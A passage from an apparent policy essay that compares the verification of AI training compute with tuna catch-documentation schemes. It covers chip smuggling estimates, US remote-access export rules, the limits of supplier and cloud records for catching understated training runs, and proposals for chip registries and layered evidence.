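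One case in the data closely resembles a fisheries reconciliation. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The comparison leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for but does not show where they went. Some could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

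Customs records provide another check. Gagern and colleagues compared importers' and exporters' figures for Atlantic bluefin, and Juniewicz did the same for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Chinese importers may have had little reason to hide the servers from their own customs officers, because selling restricted chips is not illegal within China.

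American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would very roughly equal 180,000. The 660,000 figure is meant to cover all smuggling routes, so these 180,000 should not be added to it. The customs categories are also broad, and Tom's Hardware notes that the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops.

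Comparisons of trade records can also miss goods that are falsely described. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers had been declared as electric components. If customs offices at both ends had accepted that description, a comparison of their server trade records would have missed the shipment, just as tuna statistics miss bluefin that traders label as yellowfin.

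### Chips that Chinese developers use abroad

A developer can also use chips in another country without importing any. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Customs records and estimates of chip ownership would both list those chips under Malaysia or the company that owned them, not under the developer.

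China's share of the world's AI compute therefore depends on what analysts count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes capacity that Chinese users access remotely and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of Epoch AI's world total, compared with its estimates of 5% by ownership and 10% by location. The estimates use different models, but all three could be right because they count different things.

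Remote use was mostly legal until recently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing cloud computing and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' foreign offices need a licence. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that such offices had already obtained hundreds of thousands of chips.

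A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if those companies' ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

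The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Running all year at 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European Union's reporting threshold. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

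*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) had described limits on remote access as a shift from blocking single shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. That approach suits equipment that works for years. But the new threshold measures the capacity available to customers, not the operations they perform, so the rule alone won't produce a record of training compute. It is also too new for anyone to know how well data centres will comply.

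### How small a false report the records can reveal

The most serious objection to using supplier records is that they can reveal a large hidden fleet but not a moderately understated training run. For example, a developer could train a model with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and report 0.9 × 10²⁶, just below California's threshold. The table shows how much compute a 25% error in the estimated fleet size would represent, assuming 35% utilisation.

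| Fleet (H100s) | Capacity in a year (10²⁶ FLOP) | 25% error (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,740,000 | 192 | 48 |

The hidden 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is larger than the error only for the smallest fleet. For the largest fleet, which is about the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, the error is more than 50 times the hidden amount. Uncertainty about inference, experiments and idle time would make detection even harder. The objection is therefore correct for yearly totals at large companies, and the market formula had the same limitation.

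The best reply is to compare smaller units. Suppose a cloud company's records show that a developer used one cluster of 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At full rated speed, the cluster could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reports a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that implies utilisation of about 12%, while Meta's figures for Llama 3 are consistent with 40%. The regulator can then ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. If the developer says they were serving users or running experiments, it has to account for those uses too, and there should be records of user traffic and computing jobs to check.

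Even this would miss small understatements. If the true figure was 2.7 × 10²⁶ and the developer reported 2.2 × 10²⁶, the implied utilisation would fall only from 35% to 28%, which is believable. The European Union's guidelines also accept errors of up to 30%. A false report matters most when it moves a model across a threshold, and a developer close to the threshold could do that with a small understatement.

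Checking individual clusters works only if the regulator knows about all of them, just as observers on Japanese longliners could check only the trips that crews declared. The regulator can use chip sales to find out whether a developer has more chips than it declared, and cluster records to check what the developer reports about a known site. Baker and colleagues similarly separate checks on declared uses of compute from the search for undeclared ones.

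### Monitoring closer to the source

Clarke advised CCSBT to monitor tuna as far "upstream" as access allows. A few shops, though easy to visit, give a poor sample of the trade. Large warehouses give a better one but are often impractical to monitor. An opinion piece in CyberScoop similarly calls on the United States to move chip enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor".

Fishing and AI compute differ in what a record made at the source can measure. Tuna are caught at the vessel, so a record made there measures the quantity that regulators want. Chips are made in a factory, months or years before anyone trains a model on them. Factory records can help find missing chips, but the data centre is the place closest to a training run.

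A chip registry would address the first problem by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location, and updating the record at every sale. It would resemble CCSBT's tags and catch documents and have a similar weakness. An owner could move a chip without updating its entry, so inspectors would need to visit a sample of sites. Clarke thought CCSBT's members were unlikely to agree to a system in which every trader reports the tags it handles. A registry might be easier to run for AI chips because a few makers could enter every new chip, but later owners would still have to cooperate.

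Cloud companies' records are closer to the training run. They already show which customer rented how many chips and for how long, because the companies need this for billing. They would not cover developers that own their data centres, or the part of Google's fleet that Google DeepMind uses.

Baker and colleagues go further and propose six largely independent layers of evidence about large uses of compute (thousands of chips running for several months). The fishing comparisons in the table are not from their paper.

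| Layer | Evidence it would produce | Nearest fishing equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Tracking device that crews cannot legally switch off | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Observer on deck | The strongest versions need new hardware |
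| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Count of days fished | Checking the declared work needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from crew | Depends on how many staff know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Questioning a crew in port | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | The 1996 surveillance flight | Other countries cannot easily verify it |

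Using the sensors would come closest to a reconciliation. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work to check that it was genuine, then compare the compute needed for all the declared work with an estimate based on the data centre's power use. That could narrow the uncertainty about utilisation, but researchers still have to learn how to predict a given job's power use and how to detect data designed to fool inspectors.

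Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. For now, supplier records are more practical than the technical layers and provide firmer numbers than interviews.

### Who would need to see the records

No single authority holds all the records needed to check a developer's reported compute. The European Union's AI Office can ask a developer for its training compute figure, while the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects information about American chip exports. To check the figure for a developer that trains in several countries, the AI Office would need the chip-hours on each cluster from cloud companies, and a way to confirm with chip makers or BIS that the list of clusters is complete. It would not need prices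 or the names of unrelated customers.

A regulator already receives some of this information. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has reviewed exports of some advanced chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case since January 2026. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must list any intended remote users based in China or six other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there. These lists identify possible users but do not record how much compute each one uses.

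Clarke's review shows how confidentiality can weaken a check. Japan's Fisheries Agency gave her survey data on condition that she not share it, but first removed the traders' names. She therefore could not tell which traders worked inside the wholesale markets, or establish how much tuna bypassed those markets. The agency could have protected the traders by letting her see their names but not publish them.

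The same arrangement could work for cloud records. A reviewer bound to secrecy would see customers' names and the hours they used, then publish the method, assumptions and size of the residual. Outsiders could then examine the assumptions, which they still cannot do for CCSBT's 2006 market review. For more sensitive material, such as a model's code and data, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides inspect and physically secure a small group of computers. These would run the checks without giving either side's staff access to the other's secrets.

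A regulator also has to decide what to do when a company refuses to share information. Clarke asked for Japan's landings data but had to finish the review without them. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, and suggest that AI agreements could allow the same presumption. That would be reasonable for a narrow request, such as the chip-hours on one cluster, but harder to justify if the regulator demanded the model itself.
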